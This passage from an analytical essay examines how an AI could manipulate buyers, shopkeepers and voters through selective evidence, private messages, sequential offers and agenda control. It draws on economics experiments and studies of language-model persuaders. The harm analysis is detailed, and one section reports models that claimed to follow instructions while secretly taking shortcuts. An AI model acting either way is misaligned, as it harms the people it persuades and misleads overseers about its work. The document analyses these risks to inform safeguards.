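The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the report appears for sound cars than for faulty ones. For a correct reasoner, α and β both equal 1. If α is 1/2, the buyer treats her prior odds of 3 to 7 as about 0.65 instead of 0.43. The AI can then use one report to sell her 76 cars in 100, and she loses 0.16 on average.

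Even an empty message moves such a buyer's belief from 0.3 to about 0.4, because she again discounts what she knew before. If the AI sends one empty message before its report, it can sell about 87 cars, and her average loss rises to 0.27.

Kobayashi proves that, within a broad class of updating rules, only a *divisible* rule guarantees that timing makes no difference to what a sender can achieve in any setting. A rule is divisible if a person who follows it reaches the same belief whether she processes several signals together or one by one. Grether's rule is divisible only when α is 1. Someone who gives the right weight to her prior but over-reacts to evidence, with β above 1, can still lose money, but the AI cannot increase her loss by splitting up its reports.

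### Wrong beliefs about the background facts

A person may interpret every report correctly and still go wrong because she misjudges how facts are related. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2024) consider a company and a consultant who advises it. The company wants to continue only profitable projects, while the consultant wants it to continue only sustainable ones. Each gets a payoff of 1 for an outcome it wants and 0 otherwise. In the example, 40 percent of projects are profitable, 65 percent are sustainable and 30 percent are both.

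Without advice, the company would end every project and be right 60 percent of the time, so it can guarantee itself a payoff of 0.6. If it understands how profitability and sustainability are related, the consultant's best policy gives it exactly 0.6. If it instead assumes they are unrelated, it thinks only 26 percent of projects are both profitable and sustainable, so it trusts a recommendation to continue less than it should. The consultant then has to make the recommendation more informative about profit, which raises the company's payoff to 0.643 and lowers the consultant's from 0.95 to about 0.91.

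The same mistake can also push the company's payoff below its floor. If only 20 percent of projects are both profitable and sustainable, a company that assumes 26 percent trusts the recommendation too much, and its payoff falls to 0.5 by Senkov and Kerman's formulas. They prove that ignoring the connection helps the receiver when it makes the two sides' interests seem less aligned than they are, and harms the receiver when it makes them seem more aligned. In some cases it makes no difference.

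A wrong prior has a similar effect in the car sale. Buyers who overestimate the share of sound cars fall below their floor, as before, but pessimism can help. If a buyer thinks only 20 percent of cars are sound when 30 percent are, the AI can report "good" for only a quarter of the faulty ones. She then buys 47.5 of every 100 cars and gains 0.125 on average, more than a buyer with the correct prior.

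Her pessimism helps only because the AI knows about it and offers better evidence. If the AI assumed that her prior was 0.3 and reported "good" for three in seven faulty cars, she would refuse every car and gain nothing. Under-reaction has the same drawback when the evidence comes from someone who isn't trying to sell her anything. Suppose an independent mechanic passes every sound car and three in ten faulty ones. After a pass, a buyer who updates correctly believes the car is sound with probability of about 0.59, buys it, and gains 0.09 per offer on average. A buyer with k = 1/2 reaches only 0.44 and refuses every car.

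## What experiments with people and language models show

Economists pay students to try to persuade one another in the laboratory, because theory cannot show which mistakes people make when using evidence. Computer scientists have also begun to have language models try to persuade other models.

Some experiments let the sender publish a signal policy or pick which true facts to show, as the theory assumes. Others let it make false claims or rely on fluent argument. Only the first kind directly tests how far the choice of evidence can steer someone.

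### Students who can commit to a signal policy

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran a game much like the prosecutor's. A computer draws a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guesses its color and earns $2 if she is right, while the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. With no other information, the receiver should put the chance of red at 1/3, and she has reason to guess red only if that chance rises to at least 1/2. A fully committed sender therefore does best to report "red" every time the ball is red and half the time when it is blue.

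In the 2019 working paper, Fréchette and colleagues describe 24 sessions with 384 students at New York University. Each student played 25 rounds in a fixed role, with partners who changed at random, and the analysis covers the last ten. The sender first published a signal policy, then learned the color and could secretly revise the policy. Everyone knew the chance that the computer would use the published version, which was 20, 80 or 100 percent. In half the sessions, the sender could stay silent but could not name the wrong color.

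To measure how much the senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's color and the guesses a perfect reasoner would make. A correlation of 0 means she learns nothing useful for her guess, and 1 means she always guesses correctly.

| Chance that the published policy applies | False reports allowed: theory | False reports allowed: students | False reports barred: theory | False reports barred: students |
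|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Many senders understood the purpose of commitment. When they had an 80 percent chance of being held to their published policy and were free to lie, the policies they published had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.02 for their secret revisions. Receivers understood it too, largely ignoring a published policy that had a 20 percent chance of applying but responding strongly to one that was certain to apply.

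The bottom row of the table is surprising because, under full commitment, a ban on false reports should make no difference. The sender can use silence in place of a false "red", staying silent whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue, and saying "blue" otherwise. Few students found this strategy. Many chose the policy that would have been best without commitment, a mistake that Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. Senders who make this mistake say "red" every time if they can lie, and reveal everything if they cannot.

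A capable AI would probably not make this mistake. Fréchette and colleagues also calculated which policies would have earned a sender the most against the receivers they observed. Under these policies, the correlation is 0.60 when lying is allowed and 0.75 when it isn't. A ban on false reports would therefore still help against a sender that made no mistakes, but the gap would shrink from 0.43 to 0.15.

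Real receivers also seem to need more convincing than the theory assumes. At a correlation of 0.60, a "red" report is right about 57 percent of the time instead of exactly half, so someone who acted on it would keep a small gain.

It is less clear whether the students kept any gain in practice, because their guesses followed the color less closely than a perfect reasoner's would have. Under full commitment, the correlation between guess and color was 0.68 when false reports were barred and 0.22 when they were allowed. A receiver who ignored every report and always guessed blue would be right two-thirds of the time. Receivers must have done better than that to reach a correlation of 0.68. If 0.22 is treated as a single correlation for the whole group, they did better only if they guessed red less than about 28 percent of the time. The students could therefore have done worse than if they had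 heard nothing when false reports were allowed, which was the treatment closest to Bayesian persuasion.

Fréchette and colleagues also mention an experiment by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov that compared information with money as a way to influence people. Senders kept more for themselves when they designed the receiver's information than when they designed payments. This result matters for the consent rule because people may find a payment easier to judge than the choice of evidence behind an offer.

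### Silence as a way to hide bad news

In the experiment in Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, each sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and could only reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the number, and the sender earned more the higher the guess. If receivers assumed the number was 1 whenever the sender stayed silent, a sender would earn more by revealing any number above 1.

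In a working paper by Jin and colleagues, first issued in 2015 and later revised, 324 people each played 45 rounds at Harvard Business School. Senders revealed more than 90 percent of the 4s and 5s, but 44.5 percent of the 2s and 11 percent of the 1s. Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when the number was hidden. In a version with ten numbers, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6, while receivers guessed 3.4.

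Receivers knew that senders hid bad numbers, but underestimated how often they revealed middling ones. In one treatment without feedback, receivers thought that senders revealed 28 percent of the 2s, but senders actually revealed 43 percent. Receivers therefore overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3. Across the versions of the game, their mistakes reduced their payoffs by between 9 and 13 percent of the best payoff they could have expected.

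Several plausible remedies failed:

- Some receivers played a final round for ten times the usual stakes, against a computer that repeated earlier senders' choices, and lost about the same percentage.
- Taking turns as the sender did not make people noticeably more suspicious as receivers.
- After 45 rounds, some players saw how often senders had revealed each number, but their guesses did not improve significantly in the next five rounds.

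Seeing the true number after every round did work. By the last 15 rounds, players who saw it and also switched roles had almost stopped guessing too high.

Such feedback is often missing for important offers. Most people buy few cars, and a patient who accepts a treatment may never learn how she would have done without it. An AI that deals with millions of people could gather far more experience of how they respond to its offers than any one of them has of what it tends to leave out.

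Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, repeated the game without feedback and found the same pattern. At the University of Maryland, 120 students each played 50 rounds. In the one-number version, senders revealed 5.9 percent of the 1s, 29.1 percent of the 2s and 94.6 percent of the 5s. At these rates, the hidden numbers averaged about 1.8, but receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if they inferred almost nothing from a sender's silence.

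Half of the students played a version with two secret numbers, and the sender could reveal both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected receivers to become more suspicious when they saw only one number. Senders also expected this, and revealed 33.4 percent of the 1s and 2s instead of 16.5 percent. Yet receivers' beliefs and guesses hardly changed. A car buyer who sees an excellent report on the engine may likewise fail to ask why there is no report on the brakes.

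### The best evidence from a larger pile

An AI with thousands of facts about a car can fill a page with favorable ones instead of staying silent. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection with 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. It contains balls marked A, B, C or D, and 45 percent of the balls in a red urn are As, compared with 10 percent in a yellow one. For Ds, the percentages are reversed. The sender sees the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, then shows the receiver one of those balls, or up to three in some sessions. The sender cannot change the letters. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red. She is paid for accuracy, while the sender earns more the higher the receiver's answer is.

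The receiver knows how many balls the sender had to choose from, and this should greatly affect her answer. Suppose she sees a single A. If the sender drew only that ball, the urn is red with probability 0.82. If the sender picked the best of ten, a yellow urn would also have supplied an A about 65 percent of the time, so the probability of red is only 0.60. With 50 balls, nearly every urn supplies an A, so she learns almost nothing from seeing one.

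| Balls the sender could choose from | Correct probability of red after one A | Average grade shown: theory | Average grade shown: students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 2.57 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 3.61 |

In the table, an A counts as 4, and a D or a hidden ball counts as 1. When senders had only one ball to show, they showed it 66 percent of the time. With 10 or 50 to choose from, they always showed one, usually a good one.

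Receivers became more skeptical as senders had more evidence to select from, so they took selection into account, but the probabilities they stated were still too high in every treatment. Farina and colleagues find that receivers made errors of similar size about hidden and selected evidence. Selection caused more harm overall because senders used it much more often.

A receiver who treats an A picked from 50 balls as if the sender had drawn only that ball would state a probability of 0.82 when the correct one is 0.50. Her average squared error would be about 0.35, compared with 0.25 if she had ignored the ball and kept her prior of 0.5. She would therefore fall below her floor, even though the evidence is genuine and she knows how many balls there were. On average, the students in the experiment made a smaller error than this, because they lowered their answers as the number of balls grew.

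The scruples of a minority of senders also protected the receivers. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best ball when the urn was red but consistently declined to do so when it was yellow. Their behavior made the messages more informative than the theory predicts, especially with 50 balls. An AI might lack such scruples, or lose them if its training rewarded only acceptances. People dealing with an AI would also seldom know how much evidence it had to choose from, whereas the students always knew.

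### False claims and help in judging them

Outright lies are a separate problem. *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices* (Knapp and Stelzeneder, 2026) tested whether information about the liars helps people cope with lies. The experiment used 200 envelopes, half empty and half containing $5. Each sender earned a $3 bonus if the receiver opened the envelope instead of selling it. Before learning what was inside, the sender chose the label the envelope would carry if it was empty, and 57 percent chose to claim that it contained $5. All the full envelopes carried the same claim, so it was true about 64 percent of the time.

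The 365 receivers each named the lowest price at which they would sell an envelope with that label. They then priced a lottery ticket that had the same chance of paying $5 as the envelope. A receiver who correctly judged the label should have named the same price for both, so the difference measured her error.

Knapp and Stelzeneder told some receivers the share of liars, which is close to giving them the sender's signal policy. Others got a slider that applied Bayes' rule to turn any assumed share into the correct probability, and a third group got both. Receivers without help made sizable errors, and none of the three kinds of help reduced them significantly across the whole sample. Some of the help did reduce errors among men, people with more education and people who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection. Subgroup results are weaker evidence than an effect across the whole sample,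 but these suggest that publishing an AI's signal policy could protect some buyers and leave others exposed.

Teaching people may work better. Knapp and Stelzeneder cite an online experiment by Akesson and colleagues in which fake reviews led people to choose worse products, costing them about 12 cents per dollar spent. An educational intervention cut that loss by nearly half.

### Language models as persuaders

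A language model can explain the theory of persuasion to the person it is trying to persuade. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to conversations in which the persuader sends a single message. The persuader knows the true situation and wants the listener to accept a proposal, such as taking up vertical farming. In the message, it describes the situation and gives the odds that it would be honest. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, when a car is bad, the seller will lie about it 80 percent of the time and be honest 20 percent of the time. The seller then explains why, given those odds, the buyer should accept.

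The persuader chooses the odds to win as many acceptances as possible while still making acceptance look worthwhile. He and colleagues compared two ways of presenting these odds, explicit calculations and everyday language. They also tested two methods without announced odds, ordinary conversation and a stronger appeal using rhetorical techniques. Those two mostly test fluent argument. The methods with odds are closer to Bayesian persuasion, but the favorable description in the message may be false.

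Eight models acted as persuaders, including some that He and colleagues had given extra training, and five of the eight also acted as listeners. The main test used 100 scenarios. In one setting, the persuader received the listener's prior and payoffs. In the other, both sides had to infer them from the story. The table gives the average acceptance rates for three of the persuaders.

| Persuader and setting | Odds with calculations | Odds in everyday language | Ordinary conversation | Rhetoric |
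|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prior and payoffs given | 98% | 86% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prior and payoffs given | 98% | 83% | 58% | 56% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, prior and payoffs given | 51% | 71% | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-5, inferred from the story | 93% | 96% | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, inferred from the story | 87% | 96% | 84% | 86% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, inferred from the story | 76% | 90% | 74% | 73% |

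Rhetoric added little to ordinary conversation, but announcing the odds often added a lot. Announcing them helped much less when both sides had to infer the payoffs, partly because listeners then accepted most proposals anyway. A small model could also improve with training. After He et al. trained the small Qwen model on about 1,700 successful conversations by DeepSeek-V3.1, its acceptance rate with calculations rose from 51 to 95 percent.

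Some listeners had instructions that explained Bayesian persuasion. When GPT-5 had the payoffs and used ordinary conversation, these listeners accepted 50 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the others. But when it used an argument based on the theory, with odds and calculations, both groups accepted 98 percent of the time.

These acceptance rates are hard to compare with the theory's limit, the prior divided by the threshold, because the same rate can have different explanations. A rate of 98 percent is consistent with the limit if most listeners start close to their thresholds, but it could also mean that the persuaders seldom delivered bad news, whatever odds they had announced.

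The method works without prior commitment, as He and colleagues describe it, so nothing binds the persuader to the odds it states. The high acceptance rates may therefore partly reflect misplaced trust in those odds.

He and colleagues also tested the methods on people and report that the announced odds again beat the plain methods. However, the rates in the table come from models judging other models, and stronger models have since replaced those used in the study. The study's listeners also had nothing of their own to lose.

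### Whether models do what they promise

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) provides separate evidence on whether a model's description of its own procedure can be trusted. Shin asked models to do a task by a particular method, such as opening each file individually without scripts. Under the default instructions, none of the six models followed the method in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method in all ten of its sessions and then took a shortcut each time.

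How often models followed the instructions depended heavily on the task and the tools. They did so 97 percent of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail, but only 4 percent when it was to mask private information. Compliance on the file task rose from zero to about 75 percent when Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible.

Nine people who read only the models' replies could not reliably detect the shortcuts, and they identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed the instructions. Logs of the models' actions showed the difference. Shin's models were taking shortcuts on office tasks that involved no offers, and newer systems may behave differently, but the finding still strengthens the case for keeping logs.

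### Stakes, repetition and welfare

The laboratory games pay people according to how well they decide, so researchers can measure whether evidence helped or hurt them. But the senders are students who sometimes misuse commitment or refuse to deceive. Because they face a new partner each round, they can't learn one person's bias and adjust to it, as Pan and colleagues' algorithm does. The stakes are also small. Participants in Jin and colleagues' main experiment earned $26.60 on average, so even their tenfold stakes were far below the price of a car.

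He and colleagues replaced the students with AI persuaders, but they counted every acceptance as a success, whether the offer was good or bad. None of these experiments both had an AI select true evidence for people making a series of decisions with real stakes and recorded what those people gained or lost. To check the floor, an experiment would also need a second group that made the same decisions without the AI's evidence.

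## Series of offers and group decisions

The floor covers only one decision by one person. But an AI that deals with people for years will make many offers, and some of its proposals will need the agreement of a committee or an electorate. In both cases, voluntary acceptances can add up to a loss.

### Offers that lower the value of refusing

Suppose an AI offers to move a shop's accounts onto its own system for free, which saves the shopkeeper 2. She dismisses her bookkeeper and gives up her old software. Later the AI says it will charge 4 for access. Leaving the system would now cost her 5, so she pays.

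Both acceptances meet the four conditions. When the first offer arrived, accepting looked worth 2 and refusing was worth 0. When the second arrived, accepting was worth −4 and refusing was worth −5. Her total is 2 − 4 = −2, and she would have had 0 if she had never started.

The charge is an offer if her outside option is what she would get by refusing on the day the AI announces it. If her outside option is measured from the day before the move instead, the charge is closer to a threat, because the AI first made refusal worse and then sold her a way out. The definition used here applies to each deal separately, so it counts the charge as an offer.

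She loses only if she doesn't see the charge coming. Let r be the probability she gives to the second offer when the first one arrives. If no charge follows, she keeps the 2, and if one does, she ends up with −2. The first offer is therefore worth

2(1 − r) − 2r = 2 − 4r,

and she refuses it if r is above one half.

This case has the same structure as the car sale, with the stakes doubled. The state is now whether a charge will follow, and the offer is good if none does. If she thinks there is a 0.3 chance of no charge, she refuses without further information. An AI that knows its own plans can choose what to show her about them, but it can get her to accept at most 60 percent of the time. At that rate, she breaks even on average.

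The same holds for longer series. If the shopkeeper can still get 0 by refusing every offer, and she judges correctly what may follow, she never expects less than 0. This guarantee fails only if she is short-sighted, weighing each offer by itself, or doesn't know that such follow-ups exist. If the AI repeats the pair of offers ten times, a short-sighted shopkeeper loses 20.

In the car sale, the AI can't decide whether the car is sound, but here it can decide whether to charge. If it would gain from charging and nothing prevents it, a careful shopkeeper sets r at 1 and refuses, and no message about the AI's intentions will change her mind. To get her to accept, the AI has to sign a contract that rules out the charge or make the first offer worth at least 4. An AI therefore has a reason to restrict its own later choices only when the people it faces are far-sighted rather than short-sighted.

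### Asking again after a refusal

The official who could veto a looser pollution rule faced a single proposal. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023), the proposer can make another proposal after each refusal, for as long as it likes, while the existing policy stays in force. The proposer cannot commit to what it will propose next.

Today's rule is again at 0 and the AI's preferred rule at 1, but each side's loss now grows in proportion to the distance between the rule and its ideal point. The official knows her ideal point, while the AI knows only that it is 0.6 with probability 0.9 and 0.4 otherwise. Suppose the AI can make only one proposal. The official would accept 1 if her ideal point is 0.6, but at most 0.8 if it is 0.4, and the AI does best to propose 1.

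If the AI can make another offer, a refusal of 1 suggests that the official's ideal point is 0.4, and the AI will want to lower its offer to 0.8. But an official whose ideal point is 0.6 also prefers 0.8 to 1, so she too will refuse 1 if she doesn't mind waiting. An AI whose offers only go down therefore gets no more than about 0.8. Ronald Coase described the same problem for a monopolist whose customers wait because they expect it to cut its price.

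The AI can avoid this by starting with a low offer of about 0.2. An official whose ideal point is 0.4 accepts because she expects nothing better later. An official at 0.6 refuses, because 0.2 is as far from her ideal point as 1 is. After a refusal, the AI knows it is facing the official at 0.6 and has no reason ever to propose less than 1. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this leapfrogging.

| The AI's approach | Result if her ideal point is 0.6 | Result if it is 0.4 | AI's average gain | Official's average gain |
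|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal of 1 | 1 | Veto | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Proposals that only come down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| About 0.2 first, then 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

Repeated offers can thus help or hurt the AI. In a more general version of the model, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner find conditions under which a patient proposer does almost as well as if it could commit to a whole plan. The same model can also have equilibria in which the proposer compromises quickly and sometimes does worse than it would with a single proposal. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. The official gains on average in every row, because she has private knowledge and a refusal always leaves her with today's rule.

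### How a vote can hurt every voter

Three people vote on a proposal by simple majority. There are three equally likely states, one for each voter. In each voter's state, the proposal gives that voter a payoff of −3 and each of the others a payoff of 1. The status quo gives everyone 0.

Without information, each voter expects (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3 from the proposal, so all three vote no. Suppose an AI is trying to get the proposal passed and publicly announces the true state. Two voters learn that they will gain 1 and vote yes, so the proposal passes two to one. This happens in every state, so each voter's expected payoff before the announcement is −1/3, compared with 0 if the AI had said nothing, even though the AI tells everyone the whole truth.

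The proof of the floor assumed that the same person picks what is best for her after every signal, but here a different pair picks each time. Each voter gains 1 in the two states where she votes yes and loses 3 in the state where she votes no, so she loses only when others accept an offer she voted against.

If the rule required unanimity, the proposal would never pass, because the voter about to lose 3 would block it. No partial public signal could help the AI either. A voter says yes only if she puts the probability of her own bad state at 1/4 or less, and the three voters' probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all be that low.

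Voters may reject a proposal if they know the whole truth but accept it if they know only part of it. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and three equally likely states. In each state, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two lose 1 each. If the voters know the state, two of them vote no and the proposal fails. But a politician can design a test that only rules out one state. If it rules out the state in which voter C gains, voters A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so both vote yes. Two voters are in this position whichever state is ruled out, so the proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

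Their general result concerns a politician who designs public evidence and needs k of n votes to pass a proposal. If k equals n, no voter is worse off on average than with no evidence. If k is smaller, at most k − 1 voters can be strictly better off, because if k voters gained, the politician could weaken the evidence, pass the proposal more often and still keep their votes. Under simple majority, a majority of voters therefore gain nothing from the evidence, and they strictly lose whenever the politician's best evidence has to use different results to win over different coalitions.

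This can happen even among people who would agree on every decision if they knew the facts. Suppose that out of 100 proposals, 20 are good, 20 have a mild fault and 60 have a severe one. Voter A's payoffs for the three kinds are 2, −1 and −8, voter B's are 2, −3 and −4, and voter C's are 4, −1 and −2. With the facts, all three would accept only the good proposals.

An AI that needs two votes can sort the proposals into three groups. The first contains 10 good proposals and all 20 with a mild fault, and A is barely willing to accept these. The second contains the other 10 good proposals and 5 with a severe fault, and B is barely willing to accept these. C accepts both groups. Everyone rejects the third group, which contains the remaining 55 proposals.

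| Evidence and voting rule | Proposals that pass | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | C's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full information | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| AI's best public evidence, two votes needed | 45 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| AI's best public evidence, three votes needed | 33 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.67 |

Even C, who gains under either rule, does better when the proposal needs all three votes, because the AI then has to leave out every proposal with a severe fault. More generally, Alonso and Câmara prove that if voters rank the states in the same order and would agree under full information, every voter prefers unanimity or is indifferent. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) gives conditions under which a sender that doesn't know the voters' outside options reveals more when it needs more votes.

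Voters could do even better by promising to reject anything that comes without complete evidence, but that promise is harder to enforce than a voting rule. Alonso and Câmara point out that a majority that has seen strong but incomplete evidence will want to break the promise.

A veto can also let an AI block a proposal that would benefit every voter on average. If the loss in the first example were 1.5 instead of 3, the proposal would be worth (1 + 1 − 1.5)/3, or about 0.17, to each voter, and all three would accept it uninformed. An AI could stop it just by announcing the state, since the loser would then block it every time. With public evidence, unanimity guarantees each voter at least her outside option on average, but it doesn't guarantee what the group would have got by deciding on the prior.

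### Different messages for different voters

An AI could also write to each voter separately. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters and three equally likely states of the world in which private messages always win the vote, although no public signal ever can.

Six of the seven voters form three pairs, each matched to one of three possible states. Each member of a pair gains 0.5 from the proposal in her pair's state and loses 1 in the other two, while the seventh voter always gains. A member of a pair votes yes only if she thinks her pair's state has a probability of at least 2/3. After a public signal, everyone has the same beliefs, so at most one pair can be that confident, and the proposal gets at most three votes. With private messages, the AI recommends yes to the pair that gains, to the seventh voter, and to one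 of the other four picked at random. A member of a pair who receives a yes recommendation follows it, because there is a 2/3 chance that the state is her pair's. The proposal gets four votes every time, and each of the six loses 0.5 on average.

Voters with identical interests can still be vulnerable. Suppose every voter has the car buyer's prior of 0.3 and her stakes. With a public signal, the AI can get the proposal passed at most 60 percent of the time, as in the car sale. With private messages, it can tell every voter "good" when the proposal is good and mislead only a randomly chosen bare majority when it is bad. Each voter stops believing "good" if she hears it in more than three out of seven bad cases. But in a large electorate a bare majority is only slightly more than half the voters, so the AI can mislead a majority in almost twice that many bad cases. The proposal then passes nearly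 90 percent of the time, and each voter's average payoff is close to −0.3.

The AI may not even need the commitment that its car sales depended on. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) shows that a politician with a large enough electorate can win every time by this method if the prior is between 1/3 and 1/2, even though nothing binds the politician to tell anyone the truth. A voter who hears "good" knows that she would always hear it if the proposal were good, but only about half the time if it were bad. The politician wins whether the proposal is good or bad, and so has no reason to change the messages.

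Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, use the same weakness to challenge Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a large group voting by majority is almost certain to be right if each member is independently more likely to be right than wrong. In their example, each voter starts with private information that is correct 55 percent of the time. A platform that wants option A to win sends each voter the message "A is better" whenever that is true, and with 70 percent probability when B is better. Voters know this rule and update their beliefs correctly. Even those whose private information favored B end up about 54 percent sure of A after an "A" message, so everyone votes as their message suggests. When B is better, about 70 percent of the electorate therefore vote for A. A single voter would choose B 30 percent of the time in that case, but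 a large electorate almost never does.

Gradwohl and colleagues calculate that no such scheme works once each voter's private information is right more than about 71 percent of the time. Between 67 and 71 percent, the platform can still win, but only by sending more false messages in favor of B than in favor of A. A common message has little influence, so the many "B" messages fail to sway voters who already lean towards A, while the rarer "A" messages sway some who lean towards B.

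All of these voters follow their own beliefs and ignore what the other votes might reveal, which economists call sincere voting. A strategic voter considers when her vote would change the outcome. In the 0.3 example, a good proposal gets every vote and a bad one passes by a bare majority, so her vote can be decisive only if the proposal is bad, and she should vote no even after hearing "good". *Persuading Strategic Voters* finds that when the sender uses the private messages that work best on sincere voters, it is in no voter's interest to vote sincerely. The sender can fix this with little loss by making sure that no single vote can change the outcome. With 101 voters, the AI has to mislead 52 of them instead of 51, which lowers its success rate from about 89 to 88 percent.

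*Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) shows that a sender using private messages cannot make a proposal pass every time if voting yes has a personal downside and no voter deciding alone would accept the proposal without being persuaded. A veto can also remove the advantage of private messages. Among voters who all want the same outcome but go only by their own messages, a sender does best with public communication exactly when someone holds a veto (Kerman and Tenev, 2024).

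That protection can disappear when interests conflict. In the first three-voter example under unanimity, no public signal could succeed, but private recommendations can. The AI privately recommends yes to the two voters who will gain and, two-thirds of the time, also to the voter who will lose 3. Anyone who hears yes puts her chance of losing at 1/4 and accepts. The proposal passes two-thirds of the time, and each voter loses about 0.22 on average.

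It would fail if the voters reasoned one step further. The proposal passes only if all three have heard yes, and each then loses 1/3 on average, so a voter who considers this votes no. Unanimity works much better with voters who reason this way. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, find that when the sender can tailor each voter's evidence to everyone's situation, its best policy leaves the most demanding voters indifferent and the more lenient ones strictly better off.

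Private messages are also easier to design. According to *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019), an algorithm can quickly find the best private messages for an election. Finding a public signal within any fixed factor of the best one is intractable in the worst case, under the standard computer science assumption that P differs from NP. A ban on private messages would therefore narrow what the AI can achieve and, in some large electorates, make its best policy harder to find.

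### When each decision becomes the next starting point

A shopkeeper who foresees the whole series of offers can protect herself by refusing the first, but a group may not be able to. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a group whose members have full information and think ahead to the last vote. One party, here the AI, makes every proposal. Whatever passes becomes the default for the next vote, and the default after the last vote takes effect.

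In their example there are four policies and three voters.

| | Order of preference, best first |
|---|---|
| AI | W, X, Y, Z |
| Voter 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| Voter 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| Voter 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

The default is Z. Over three rounds, the AI proposes Y, then X, then W, and a majority of the three voters approves each proposal. All three voters prefer Z to W, the final outcome.

Working backward from the last round shows why voters 1 and 3 go along. In that round, the AI will propose its favorite among the policies that can beat the default, so a default of Z would lead to Y, Y to X, and X to W. With two rounds left, Z therefore leads to X, and Y leads to W. The first-round vote on Y is thus in effect a choice between W, if Y passes, and X, if it fails. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer W to X, so they vote yes, and they do so again in the next two rounds for the same reason.

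Voter 1 likes Z best but can't keep it. If she votes no, the others will move the group away from Z in a later round. The four conditions assume that a person who refuses still gets her outside option, but a single voter can't secure hers by refusing. Under a unanimity rule she could, and the group would stay at Z, because every other policy is worse than Z for at least one voter.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues call a problem *manipulable* if, for every policy except the proposer's favorite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer. If a manipulable problem has a finite list of policies and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, the proposer gets its favorite in every equilibrium, from any starting point, given enough rounds. One round fewer than the number of policies is always enough. The proposer doesn't need to commit to later proposals in advance, since at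 each step it can propose whatever it likes best among the policies that would pass.

If a policy has at least three separate dimensions and people judge it by its distance from their ideal, the problem is manipulable for almost every combination of ideal points, even when the voters nearly agree and the proposer wants something far from what they want. Problems that involve dividing money are manipulable under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, because the proposer can always take one voter's share and use it to make everybody else better off. Three rounds are enough if a proposal needs no more than two-thirds of the votes, and four are enough if it needs three-quarters. A proposer facing a one-dimensional question can therefore gain by attaching payments or unrelated issues to it.

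The proposer also benefits from a deadline. Suppose there is no deadline, and the AI can keep proposing amendments until it chooses to stop or loses a vote. Once at Y, the group will reject X, because it knows the AI would next move from X to W, and a majority prefers Y to W. Starting from Z, the AI therefore gets only Y. With a fixed last round, it could propose X in that round, and the group would accept because the AI could not go on to W.

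### People whom nobody asks

Many deals affect people who, unlike outvoted voters, have no say in them. Suppose every faulty car also costs other road users 2 in accidents. Under the AI's best signal policy, the buyers break even, but the 30 faulty cars it sells per 100 offers cost other road users 60. If the AI had either told buyers the truth or told them nothing, nobody would have bought a faulty car.

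These losses don't affect the buyers' acceptance threshold, so the AI could sell just as many cars if each faulty one cost other road users 200 instead of 2. Those road users would then lose 6,000 in total.

Offers to one person can also lower another's outside option. In a variant of the shopkeeper example, she never accepts a first offer, but the AI pays the town's only bookkeeper 2 to retire, and he gladly accepts. The shopkeeper will now lose 5 unless she buys the AI's service for 4, so she buys it. The two offers have the same values as before, but now he gains 2 and she loses 4. Foresight would have saved her when both offers came to her, but it helps little here. She could pay the bookkeeper to stay if she heard about the deal in time, but the AI can bid up to the 4 it expects to charge her, so keeping him would cost her almost as much as buying the service.

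A strict reading of the consent rule, like the taboo in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, would require the AI to get the shopkeeper's agreement before it pays the bookkeeper. But giving a veto to everyone a deal affects would stop most deals, because almost every deal affects somebody else, if only by changing a price.

### When a group counts as consenting

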